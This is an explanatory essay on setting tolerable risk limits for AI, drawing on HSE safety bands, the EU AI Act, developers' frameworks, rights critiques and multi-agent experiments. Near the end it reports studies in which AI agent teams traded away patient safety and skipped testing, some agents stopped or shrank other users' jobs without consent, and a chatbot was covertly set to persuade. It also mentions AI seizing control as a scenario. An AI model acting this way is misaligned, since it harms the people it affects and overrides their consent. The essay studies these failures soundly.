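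### Acceptable, tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three bands. HSE rules out unacceptable risks whatever their benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. Broadly acceptable risks are so small that people ignore them in daily life. Tolerable risks fall in between, and people put up with them for their benefits, but only if somebody keeps reducing them.

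HSE's guidelines for the risk of death are:

| Yearly chance of death | HSE's judgement |
|---|---|
| More than 1 in 1,000 for a worker | Unacceptable, except for fairly exceptional groups |
| More than 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Unacceptable |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable |
| Less than 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

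The TU Delft textbook chapter *Safety Standards* converts annual risks of death into lost life expectancy. Constant exposure to an extra risk of 1 in 10,000 a year shortens the average life by about 117 days, and a risk of 1 in a million shortens it by about one day.

"As low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, is a test of cost. Suppose a chemical plant exposes each of its 200 neighbours to a 1 in 20,000 chance of death a year, which is in the tolerable band. On average, the plant would kill one neighbour every 100 years. A better valve would halve the risk for 20 years, preventing a tenth of a death on average. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which the agency has since withdrawn, valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, so the valve's benefit is about £165,000.

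Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, the company would buy the valve only if it cost less than the £165,000 benefit. Under ALARP, the company must buy it unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The closer the risk is to being unacceptable, the more the company has to spend to reduce it. The guidance mentions a suggested upper limit of ten times the benefit, which would require the company to spend up to £1.65 million if the risk were close to unacceptable.

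### When one accident kills many people

A limit on each person's risk doesn't limit the total harm. TU Delft gives the example of a car with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing someone through a technical fault. If the maker sells 1,000 cars, there will be about one death a century. If it sells 10 million, there will be about 100 deaths a year, although each driver is as safe as before. Harm from a rare fault in a popular chatbot would add up in the same way.

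Large accidents also have separate limits. HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. HSE derived this figure from studies of the industrial plants on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Parliament debated the studies and, after improvements to the plants, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

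To extend such a limit to accidents of other sizes, engineers draw a frequency-consequence line:

F(N) ≤ C ÷ N^α

F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, C is the frequency permitted for accidents that kill at least one, and α sets how steeply the line falls. If α is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. If α is 2, it must be 100 times rarer. Starting from HSE's figure, the two lines give these limits:

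| Deaths in one accident | Limit if α = 1 | Limit if α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | Once in 5,000 years | Once in 5,000 years |
| 500 or more | Once in 50,000 years | Once in 500,000 years |
| 5,000 or more | Once in 500,000 years | Once in 50 million years |

Engineers call the first line risk-neutral because an accident that kills 50 people every 5,000 years and one that kills 500 every 50,000 years both average one death a century. The second line is risk-averse because it allows accidents ten times as large to cause only a tenth as many deaths on average. The Netherlands uses a line with α = 2 for industrial sites. Its value for accidents that kill 50 or more people is once in 2.5 million years, which is 500 times stricter than HSE's. However, Dutch authorities can allow a site to exceed the line if they give reasons.

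Supporters of the steeper line point out that the public reacts far more strongly to 1,000 deaths in one explosion than to 1,000 deaths in separate car crashes. Critics object that the money spent to prevent one death in a disaster could often prevent several in ordinary accidents. HSE's withdrawn guidance said that research had cast doubt on building this aversion into the calculations, and it told inspectors to rely on the average number of deaths instead.

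A line is useful for spotting sites that need attention, but it is a poor way to rank them. Even a neutral line can fail a plant that would kill fewer people on average than one that passes. Suppose the only possible accident at one plant would kill 50 people once in 4,000 years. The plant fails HSE's test, with an average of 12.5 deaths per thousand years. A second plant could have one accident that kills 50 people once in 5,000 years and another that kills ten people once in 1,250 years. It stays within the neutral line at every point, yet it would average 18 deaths per thousand years.

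Someone must also divide the total acceptable risk among the companies that create it. If ten AI developers each kept the chance of a 50-death disaster to once in 5,000 years, the public would face one about every 500 years. TU Delft describes a Dutch method that divides a national limit among sites, so doubling the number of sites halves the accident frequency allowed at each.

The frontier AI laws in California and New York define a catastrophe by a similar number of casualties, but neither specifies how often one would be tolerable.

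### What AI law leaves blank

The European Commission's *Article 9*, the current text of the AI Act's risk test, requires "acceptable" residual risk for each hazard in a high-risk system and for the system as a whole. It sets no numerical threshold and doesn't specify who decides what is acceptable, so in practice the provider decides. For example, a company whose software shortlists 12% of qualified men and 10% of equally qualified women decides for itself whether that gap is small enough.

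Legislators considered more detailed wording on acceptable risk. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) compares the Commission's and Parliament's drafts. The Commission wanted providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Parliament wanted residual risks to be "reasonably judged" acceptable, with help from experts and outside stakeholders where relevant. It also wanted providers to weigh safeguards against a system's benefits. The final article adopts Parliament's phrase "technically feasible" but omits "reasonably" and the references to stakeholders and benefits.

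Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), maps the Act onto HSE's three bands, with banned practices as unacceptable, high-risk systems as tolerable and spam filters as broadly acceptable. This helps explain the Act's design, but the term "gross disproportion" does not appear in Article 9, so a provider can't be sure that the ALARP test applies. Teichmann also acknowledges that the Act leaves developers, standards bodies and regulators to work out how much bias or loss of privacy is acceptable. The next section covers whether any violation of a right can be an "acceptable" risk.

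The EU's rules for the most capable models are more detailed. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires a company to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based on what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. The company must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, or soon won't be, the company must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and assess the risk again before going ahead.

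The company must also leave a safety margin for what it may have got wrong. Suppose it decides that a model would be too dangerous if it could solve 60% of a set of hacking problems. Testing may have understated the model's score by 8 percentage points, and better tools may add another 7 after release. The company should then act as if the limit were 45%. A rival might allow only 5 points for the same uncertainties and act at 55%. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" and lists the kinds of error it should cover, but doesn't specify its size.

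The requirement to judge the overall risk is easy to overlook. If a model posed five independent risks, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 4.9%, which a company might reject even if it accepted each risk on its own. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers, in their own frameworks, mostly judge risks one at a time and often leave out the safety margin.

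The table compares these rules with limits from other industries. The aviation figure, which Ziosi and colleagues cite, covers failures that would stop an aircraft from continuing its flight and landing safely.

| Rule | Limit | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | One such failure in a billion flight-hours | The federal aviation regulator |
| British industrial sites | An accident killing 50 or more once in 5,000 years | HSE, following a decision by ministers |
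| AI Act, Article 9 | An "acceptable" residual risk | The provider |
| EU Code of Practice | Tiers of capability, with an "appropriate" margin | The company, which must justify them to the AI Office |
| California and New York | None | The developer |

The Code, which the European Commission says independent experts prepared, gives a procedure for setting limits but leaves each company to choose the values. In its report to the AI Office, the company must justify its decision, describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and disclose whether outsiders influenced the decision. Officials can challenge this reasoning, but they have no public figure to compare the company's limits with.

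### Capability thresholds in developers' frameworks

Leading developers began writing such limits before the law required them. Jackson and colleagues trace the practice partly to a 2024 international summit in Seoul, where 16 developers signed safety commitments. Many have since published frontier safety frameworks, their policies for handling dangerous capabilities.

Most of these frameworks use capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities in a few areas, including biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model's capability is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical if it could open up new ones. A High model must have safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a Critical model must also have them during development.

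OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the definition for self-improvement, under which a model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant. One can't estimate from this definition how many people might be hurt, or how often.

A capability threshold, unlike a limit on risk, doesn't account for conditions outside the model. If companies that make synthetic DNA checked their orders more carefully, the risk of a biological attack would fall, but a model that could help plan one would still exceed the threshold. Wider access to the model could raise the risk without changing whether the model exceeds the threshold. Ziosi and colleagues add that capability thresholds are badly suited to harms that don't show up in a model's performance, such as violations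 of fundamental rights.

The great advantage of capability thresholds is that a developer can test for a capability before release, without guessing how many terrorists will try to use it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It reached this conclusion within days of the tests. An estimate of the yearly damage from Astra would have taken much longer and been easier to dispute.

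OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra with a Critical rating for cybersecurity, so it will sell a model that reaches even its highest threshold. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies use thresholds differently. In its 2025 framework, Meta treated some as points at which to stop development or release, while OpenAI and Anthropic used theirs mainly to trigger stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's policy shows how much such limits can change. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, in 2023. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, but the third version, announced in February 2026, relies more on plans and public reporting (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*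 (2026), which took effect in July, contains recommendations for the industry, a roadmap for the company's own safety work, regular Risk Reports and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Since April, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, request outside reviews of those reports.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI thought it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow. Both points can be right, because outsiders learn more from an honest policy but get little protection from a limit that a company can rewrite when it becomes inconvenient.

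### Setting a limit on risk itself

Some researchers want to decide how much risk is tolerable first instead, and then derive the capability thresholds from that. Suppose a government adopted HSE's figure and said that no model should cause an attack that kills at least 50 people more than once in 5,000 years. Experts might estimate that two groups a year would attempt such an attack with a model's help. If the model scored 40% on a biology test, each attempt would have a 1 in 4,000 chance of success, which means an attack every 2,000 years. At a score of 30%, the chance would be 1 in 20,000, or an attack every 10,000 years. The threshold would therefore have to be between the two scores.

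The safety margin matters because such estimates are so uncertain. If the experts' estimate for the weaker model were three times too low, there would be an attack about every 3,300 years, and that model would exceed the limit too. A cautious government would therefore set the threshold well below 30%.

This method separates two jobs that developers now combine. The first is deciding how often a disaster would be tolerable, such as once every 5,000 years or once every 50,000, which is a choice about values. The second is working out which test score corresponds to that rate, which is a job for specialists. Ziosi and colleagues describe proposals to seek the public's views on the tolerable rate, for example through panels that represent different interests. Jackson and colleagues point to a different tradition, found in treaties on chemical and biological weapons, of treating some dangers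 as intolerable however unlikely they are.

A developer that made its own estimates could still choose convenient assumptions, but under a public limit it would at least have to defend them against a figure it had not picked.

### Whose interests set the limit

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who study technology regulation at Oxford, argue that the AI Act confuses trustworthy AI with AI whose risks experts have judged acceptable. Accepting a risk on other people's behalf is a political decision, though it can look technical when an engineer makes it while filling in a compliance file. For example, a rejected job applicant might reasonably ask who agreed that a gap of two percentage points between groups of applicants was fair.

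The people who accept a risk may also not be the people who bear it. TU Delft uses accident statistics to estimate the yearly risks of death that people seem to accept, from 1 in 100 for mountain climbing, which they choose and enjoy, to 1 in a million for the imposed risk of living near a factory that brings them no benefit. Many risks from AI belong near the stricter end of this scale. If criminals use a chatbot to help them steal a hospital's records, the patients affected may never have used it, while its developer earns money from subscriptions.

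A low average risk can hide this kind of unfairness. In the late 1990s, a member of the British public had about a 1 in 1.5 million chance of dying in a gas accident each year, a risk HSE would normally consider broadly acceptable. HSE still took firm enforcement action, because some landlords were saving money by skipping simple safety checks and putting their tenants, many of whom were young, at risk.

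Competition can loosen limits further. Some developers measure only marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what is already available. If each new model may be 10% riskier than the best rival model, ten releases could raise the risk to about 2.6 times its original level without any company breaking its rule. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require the new system to be at least as safe overall. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective. GovAI fears that other companies will use Anthropic's new policy as an excuse to weaken theirs.

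Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that judgements about acceptable risk depend on values, but they defend leaving room for judgement. They borrow the idea of reasonableness from negligence law, where courts in many countries consider how likely and severe a harm is, what precautions would cost, and how much those precautions would reduce the activity's usefulness. For example, limiting cars to five kilometres an hour would save lives, but nobody does so because it would make cars far less useful. Similarly, running a surgical tool that cuts with electricity at low power would make it safer but stop it from cutting.

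A rule that ignores cost can also encourage dishonesty. When the Commission insisted that makers of medical devices reduce risks as far as possible regardless of cost, certification bodies complained that they no longer knew how much risk reduction to require. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. Under a test of reasonableness, a company can show its calculation to a regulator, who can dispute it. This test can also be stricter, since a system with trivial benefits may be unacceptable even after its maker has done everything feasible to make it safe.

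A reasonableness test answers the demand for zero risk well, but only partly answers the complaint about who decides. Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledge this, and call for detailed guidance from regulators and a real say for the people affected. The test also sets no upper limit on risk, so a model's benefits, if large enough, could outweigh almost any danger to people who receive none of them. HSE avoids this by combining a cost test with an upper limit that benefits normally can't override.

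Britain's experience suggests that the public can take part in setting such a limit. HSE first published its account of tolerable nuclear risks in 1988, on the recommendation of Sir Frank Layfield, who had led a public inquiry into a proposed power station. Some people objected that public discussion would only stir up fears. HSE replied that many people were already worried and ought to have an accurate account of the risks. The public doesn't always judge an activity by how often it kills people. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in 1993, a consultation supported licensing for companies that run such activities, even though deaths were rare.

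HSE's example is harder to copy for frontier AI, which has much less established good practice to rely on. HSE requires companies to follow such practice first, such as putting a guard on a dangerous machine, whatever the estimated risk. Its numerical limits are mainly a backstop, and it says the upper ones "rarely bite" because most industries do much better. An AI regulator would have to rely more on a numerical limit, using risk estimates that are far less reliable than those for a chemical plant. A government could still publish a limit now and require companies to explain how they meet it, but it would need people able to check the explanations.

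## Rights violations and harms spread across many systems

A limit like HSE's works because people agree on what a death is, and investigators can usually trace an industrial death to a particular site. This approach is harder to apply to rights because people disagree about when restricting a right becomes violating it. It also works poorly for harms that build up across many AI systems, since each system can stay within its own limit while the total damage becomes severe.

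### Protection above a threshold

Suppose a company uses software that converts CVs into a common format. The software drops an applicant's foreign degree, and a recruiter rejects the application. Under GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the applicant can demand a copy of the data and have it corrected, however risky the software is. The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation, but only of decisions that rely on high-risk systems, and this software is probably exempt from being classed as high-risk.

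Leufer and Hidvegi (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* that the shift from a rights-based approach in the GDPR to a risk-based one in the AI Act weakens the protection of human rights. A rights-based law protects everyone, while a risk-based law mainly protects people from systems above a threshold, so how well it works depends heavily on whether legislators have set the threshold correctly.

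Hidvegi, Leufer and Massé (2021) had made a similar case before the Commission proposed the Act, in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*, an essay from the digital rights group Access Now. They object that companies have an interest in playing down the risks of their own products, and that a dangerous system escapes oversight if somebody wrongly classes it as low-risk. One example is software that guesses people's gender from their faces, which many people considered trivial even though it systematically misclassifies trans people. They also argue that the EU should ban some uses, such as mass biometric surveillance, because no safeguard could make them compatible with human rights.

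For everything else, Access Now wanted developers and deployers to show through a human rights impact assessment that their AI wouldn't violate rights. Risk could then be a factor in deciding what should follow from the assessment. This would cover the CV software, but it would also require an assessment of every spam filter, and regulators would have time to read very few of the assessments.

Like risk-based AI regulation, GDPR ties some obligations to risk, requiring impact assessments only for high-risk uses of data. Access Now accepts this but points out that people's rights under GDPR don't depend on risk, quoting a statement by Europe's data protection authorities that these rights apply "regardless of the level of the risks".

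The AI Act also leaves GDPR and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights in force, so the applicant with the missing degree still has some protection. Tafani's *GDPR could protect us from the AI Act* quotes Leufer, Hidvegi and Alessia Zornetta welcoming this. Tafani warns that large technology companies are now attacking the laws that still protect rights. If legislators weakened GDPR, the AI Act's threshold would matter much more.

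### How courts weigh rights

Access Now calls rights "non-negotiable" and says they cannot be balanced against companies' interests. This is true of a few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, but European courts weigh most rights against other aims. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights even includes the freedom to conduct a business.

Courts use a proportionality test. Suppose a city wants to detect benefit fraud by combining residents' tax, housing and medical records. A judge would ask whether

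1. a law clearly allows it;
2. the city has a legitimate aim;
3. combining the records would help to achieve that aim;
4. a less intrusive method, such as using tax records alone, would work as well;
5. the loss of privacy is out of proportion to the benefit.

The Charter also protects the essence of each right, which a government can't remove whatever the benefits.

In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined official records to flag people who might be committing welfare fraud. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but held that the law behind SyRI didn't fairly balance that aim against privacy, partly because people couldn't check how the system worked.

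Proportionality and risk assessment both compare benefits with harms, but proportionality gives individuals more protection. Suppose fraud software saves a city €10 million a year and wrongly stops payments to 200 families. An official might call those errors an acceptable residual risk. In court, one of the families could require the city to justify stopping their payments, and could win even if the software benefited the city as a whole.

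The existence of this test is a good reason to think rights can be weighed, but it does little to justify Article 9 of the AI Act. Under that article, the company selling a system does the weighing and has no duty to hear from the people affected.

### When the risk depends on values

The sociology of risk suggests a more basic problem. Regulators of older technologies, such as nuclear power, tried to separate the engineers' estimate of a risk from the political decision to accept it, though they never fully succeeded.

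When rights are at stake, estimating a risk cannot be separated from the political judgement the estimate is supposed to inform. Nobody can say how severe a discriminatory ranking is without first deciding how much equality matters compared with, say, an employer's freedom to choose staff. Vargas and De Gregorio describe a wider change of this kind in European digital policy, where risk regulation is coming to rely more on constitutional values and less on scientific evidence.

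The AI Act allows the Commission to add a use to the high-risk list if it is at least as risky as the uses already there. This test is hard to apply because the Act gives no method for comparing, for example, a threat to a fair trial with a threat to a child's education. Standards bodies may make some of these choices, although they have little experience with fundamental rights.

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguished risks, which come from a person's own decisions, from dangers, which come from other people's. In these terms, an employer that buys a tool to rank job applicants takes a risk, while the applicants face a danger. Making the tool "trustworthy" doesn't help the applicants much if they can't act on their distrust.

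Like judgments about rights, HSE's limits on deaths depend on values, as does the decision to count deaths and not injuries. But once HSE has chosen a limit, inspectors can count deaths without debating those values again. An assessor can do only part of this for rights, for example by measuring how often a tool wrongly rejects qualified women. That measurement gives some evidence of how often harm occurs, but someone has to explain in words why the harm is serious.

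### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they use it. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It doesn't cover AI used in critical infrastructure. A city council that uses AI to rank job applicants will therefore have to do an assessment, but an ordinary private employer using the same tool won't.

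The council must describe

- how it will use the tool in its hiring process;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people the tool is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to those groups;
- how people will oversee the tool;
- what the council will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

Under Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, the council must carry out the assessment before first using the tool, update the information when it changes and send the results to the national authority. In similar cases it can reuse an earlier assessment or rely on one from the provider. If a GDPR impact assessment already covers some of the same points, the new assessment only has to supplement it, according to the copy of the law published by the German firm DATUREX.

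Article 27 doesn't require the authority to approve the assessment, and it doesn't set a level of harm at which the council must give up the tool. The council also has no binding duty under the article to consult applicants. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes the narrow duty as typical of the Act, whose main provisions use "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights".

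On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft questionnaire that deployers will have to fill in for the fundamental rights impact assessment. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office wrote it with help from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, and its questions follow the list in Article 27. A draft explanatory notice covers who must do the assessment, when to do it, and how it relates to the provider's duties. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office is looking for deployers to try the questionnaire on their systems. The duty to do the assessment applies from 2 December 2027. The Commission also plans an automated version, which would save a small council time but could make it easier to fill in the form without much thought.

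*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out a separate method that shows how an assessor might avoid false precision. The method is for researchers who apply for EU funding and isn't official guidance. The researcher rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without turning the levels into numbers or averaging across rights (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*).

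The ban on averaging is sensible. Suppose an assessor used numbers and gave a hiring tool 1 out of 4 each for its effects on privacy, free expression and education, and 4 out of 4 for discrimination. The average would be 1.75, which looks mild even though the tool does the worst possible damage to one right. Keeping the ratings separate makes that damage visible, but the council still has to decide whether to use the tool.

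### Accidents, misuse and structural risk

A rights assessment covers one deployer and one system, but some harms don't start with a single deployer or system. In a 2019 Lawfare article, *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that people usually sort the dangers of AI into accidents, in which a system fails, and misuse, in which someone uses it to do harm. Both categories focus on the last step before the damage. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, which comes from the way AI changes people's incentives and surroundings, even if every system works and nobody means any harm.

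In 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car was slow to recognise the pedestrian, and engineers had turned off its emergency brake. They feared that frequent braking would make the car look bad at a time when they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who might cancel the programme. A better sensor would have addressed the accident without removing the pressure on the engineers.

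AI could make nuclear war more likely even if the technology worked as intended. If AI made submarines easier to find, a country might fear losing its submarine-based missiles in a surprise attack and become more willing to fire first in a crisis. Risk assessors could correctly conclude that the detection software was accurate and secure, yet miss this danger.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk leads to catastrophe through one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing control. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller harms that weaken society until it can't survive a shock it would once have withstood. Kasirzadeh's scenario combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. If people no longer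 trust official announcements, for example, an attack on the power grid could cause far more panic than it would have ten years earlier.

The laws in California and New York require a single incident, so they cover decisive risks but not accumulative ones. The EU's legal definition of systemic risk is broader and can include harm to society as a whole, but each provider still has to assess its own model. Every provider could reasonably say that its chatbot accounts for only a small part of a general decline in trust.

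### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes the most ambitious argument about accumulative harm. It begins by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and cultures need people to create and pass on ideas. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate.

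If AI does more and more work better or more cheaply, competition will push companies and governments to rely on people less. A company that keeps human managers may lose business to one that doesn't, and an army that is cautious about using AI may fall behind its rival. People will lose bargaining power as they are needed less, since a strike has little effect if machines do the work.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that one change would speed up others. For instance, companies that grew rich from AI could use their wealth to influence politics, and a government that drew most of its revenue from those companies would have less reason to listen to citizens. People could permanently lose control of their future without any AI trying to seize power.

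Some historical evidence supports the political step, since governments that live on oil revenue are often less accountable than those that live on taxes. But critics can point out that people don't always need to be economically useful to have power. Pensioners influence elections in most democracies, and shareholders control companies in which they do no work. Citizens could keep their influence by owning AI companies directly or through the state.

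This objection is strong as long as voting and property rights remain secure. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that these rights depend on human police, judges and officials, and that the argument is about what happens when AI replaces them too.

Another objection is that AI systems that faithfully served their owners would warn them about the danger. But a warning may not be enough if everyone is caught in the same competition. Two countries in an arms race can both know they would be safer without the race.

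The argument also assumes that AI will replace people in most important roles. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect slower adoption, with many people's jobs shifting toward controlling AI. If they are right, institutions will have decades to adapt. AI's capabilities have improved very quickly since they wrote the paper, but a company can buy a capable model long before it trusts that model to run the business.

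The disagreement is over whether institutions can keep serving people they no longer need. Nobody can give a useful probability for that, and no single product launch would be the right moment to estimate one. Governments could at least watch for early signs, such as a fall in the share of national income that goes to workers or in the share of tax revenue that comes from wages.

### One hundred deployments

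Some harms spread across many systems are easier to calculate. Suppose 100 hospitals each use a different AI tool to decide which emergency patients to see first, and each tool has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that no tool fails that year is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. The chance of at least one failure is therefore about 63%, although each hospital faces a risk of only 1%.

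If all 100 hospitals use the same model, and the only possible failure is a flaw that affects every copy, the chance of any failure falls to 1%, but a failure affects all 100 hospitals at once. The table also shows a mixed case, with a 0.5% chance of a separate failure at each hospital and a 0.5% chance of a shared one.

| | Different tools, independent failures | One model, shared failure only | Half independent, half shared |
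|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of failure at each hospital | 1% | 1% | About 1% |
| Chance that at least one hospital fails | 63% | 1% | 40% |
| Average number of failures a year | 1 | 1 | About 1 |
| Chance that all 100 fail | Practically zero | 1% | 0.5% |

An assessor who looked at one hospital would see about the same risk in every column, and the average number of failures is also about the same. The columns differ in how often the failures coincide. If nearby hospitals can take in patients from up to nine failed ones, failures will exceed that limit about once in 13 million years with the independent tools and once in a century with the shared model.

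Sharing a model can also turn an ordinary error into a violation of rights. Suppose hiring tools wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If ten employers use tools that make independent mistakes, the chance that all ten wrongly reject the same person is about one in 10 million. If they all use the same tool with the same criteria, the chance is one in five. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, but when they share a tool, many more qualified people cannot get a job with any of them.

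A shared model also has advantages. Its maker may be able to afford better testing than 100 small suppliers could, and can fix a flaw everywhere at once. If the shared model's yearly chance of failure were 0.01% instead of 1%, hospitals might sensibly accept the risk of it failing in all of them together.

Experiments suggest that agents running on the same model tend to make the same choices. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs, but only if they didn't crowd into the same option. Groups using the model Sol completed 5.12 jobs on average when researchers gave all nine agents the same number in their instructions, and 7.25 when each agent got a different number. Gemini groups improved from 5.50 to 7.25. The agents' overall preference for the most popular option barely changed,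 so the gain came from spreading the choices better within each group. Different numbers didn't help agents using the model Haiku, which picked the same option in every condition.

### Teams that are less safe than their members

Interaction between AI agents can also cause harm that tests of a single agent would miss. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared one AI agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers all running on the same model. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal.

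The agents were instructed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. They couldn't do both, so the experiment measured which goal they sacrificed. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 a patient on average, and the budget would cover treatment for only 14 people.

Teams of agents gave up more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 but only about one point for the less capable Sonnet 4.6. In another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore couldn't have predicted a team's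 behaviour from its model's general ability or from a team's results on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it was missing patients and try to fix it. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the gap fell to four points after the researchers accounted for those three behaviours. This is good but not conclusive evidence, because the AI model that labelled the behaviours knew each run's result, and the same explanation worked much less well for the news task.

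Letting agents review each other's work or talk in a group chat didn't reliably help. Teams did best when one agent was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any part of it, and the manager wrote down the safety requirements at the start. These changes brought teams close to the single agent's level on most models, though Opus 4.6 was still eight points short on the news task. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently.

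These results clearly show a harm that an assessment of one agent would miss, which supports critics of risk control. They also lend some support to its defenders, because naming a person responsible for safety worked, and that is standard risk management.

### Agents that serve different people

The remedy depends on someone being in charge of the team. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that act for different users and share a limited resource, as could happen when several people's assistants edit one group booking. It used five models and 77 scenarios to compare teams where each user had their own agent against a single coordinator that served everyone.

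In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Teams using Claude Opus 5 completed work worth 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator. When the agents couldn't communicate, the figure fell to 7%. Larger teams also had more idle members. Among Sonnet 5 agents, the share that did any work at all fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents using OpenAI's and Alibaba's models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent.

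In a simulated clinic, agents tried to book urgent patients into a full calendar. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded 70% of the time and the coordinator 85%. In 80% of the cases the teams missed, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end, so missing information was often not the reason they failed.

Simple changes helped here too. Across all the clinic scenarios, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. For group orders and bookings, Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts with a rule that stopped an agent from checking out until it had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns respected the request the team had ignored, compared with 46% of reruns without the rule.

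No single fix worked in every setting, and any fix needs someone with the power to impose it. A clinic can set rules for agents that use its calendar, but when agents from many companies interact on the open internet, there may be no one with that power. Each company can correctly report that its own agent was trying to help its user. The losses in these experiments were mostly wasted resources and missed appointments, so the experiments show how such failures arise, but not that the failures would become catastrophic.

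### Does quiet persuasion add up?

Evidence is more reassuring on another accumulative harm that many people fear, in which a company slowly changes public opinion by instructing its chatbot to favour one side. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to a custom-built chatbot. For the next eight weeks, some had a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

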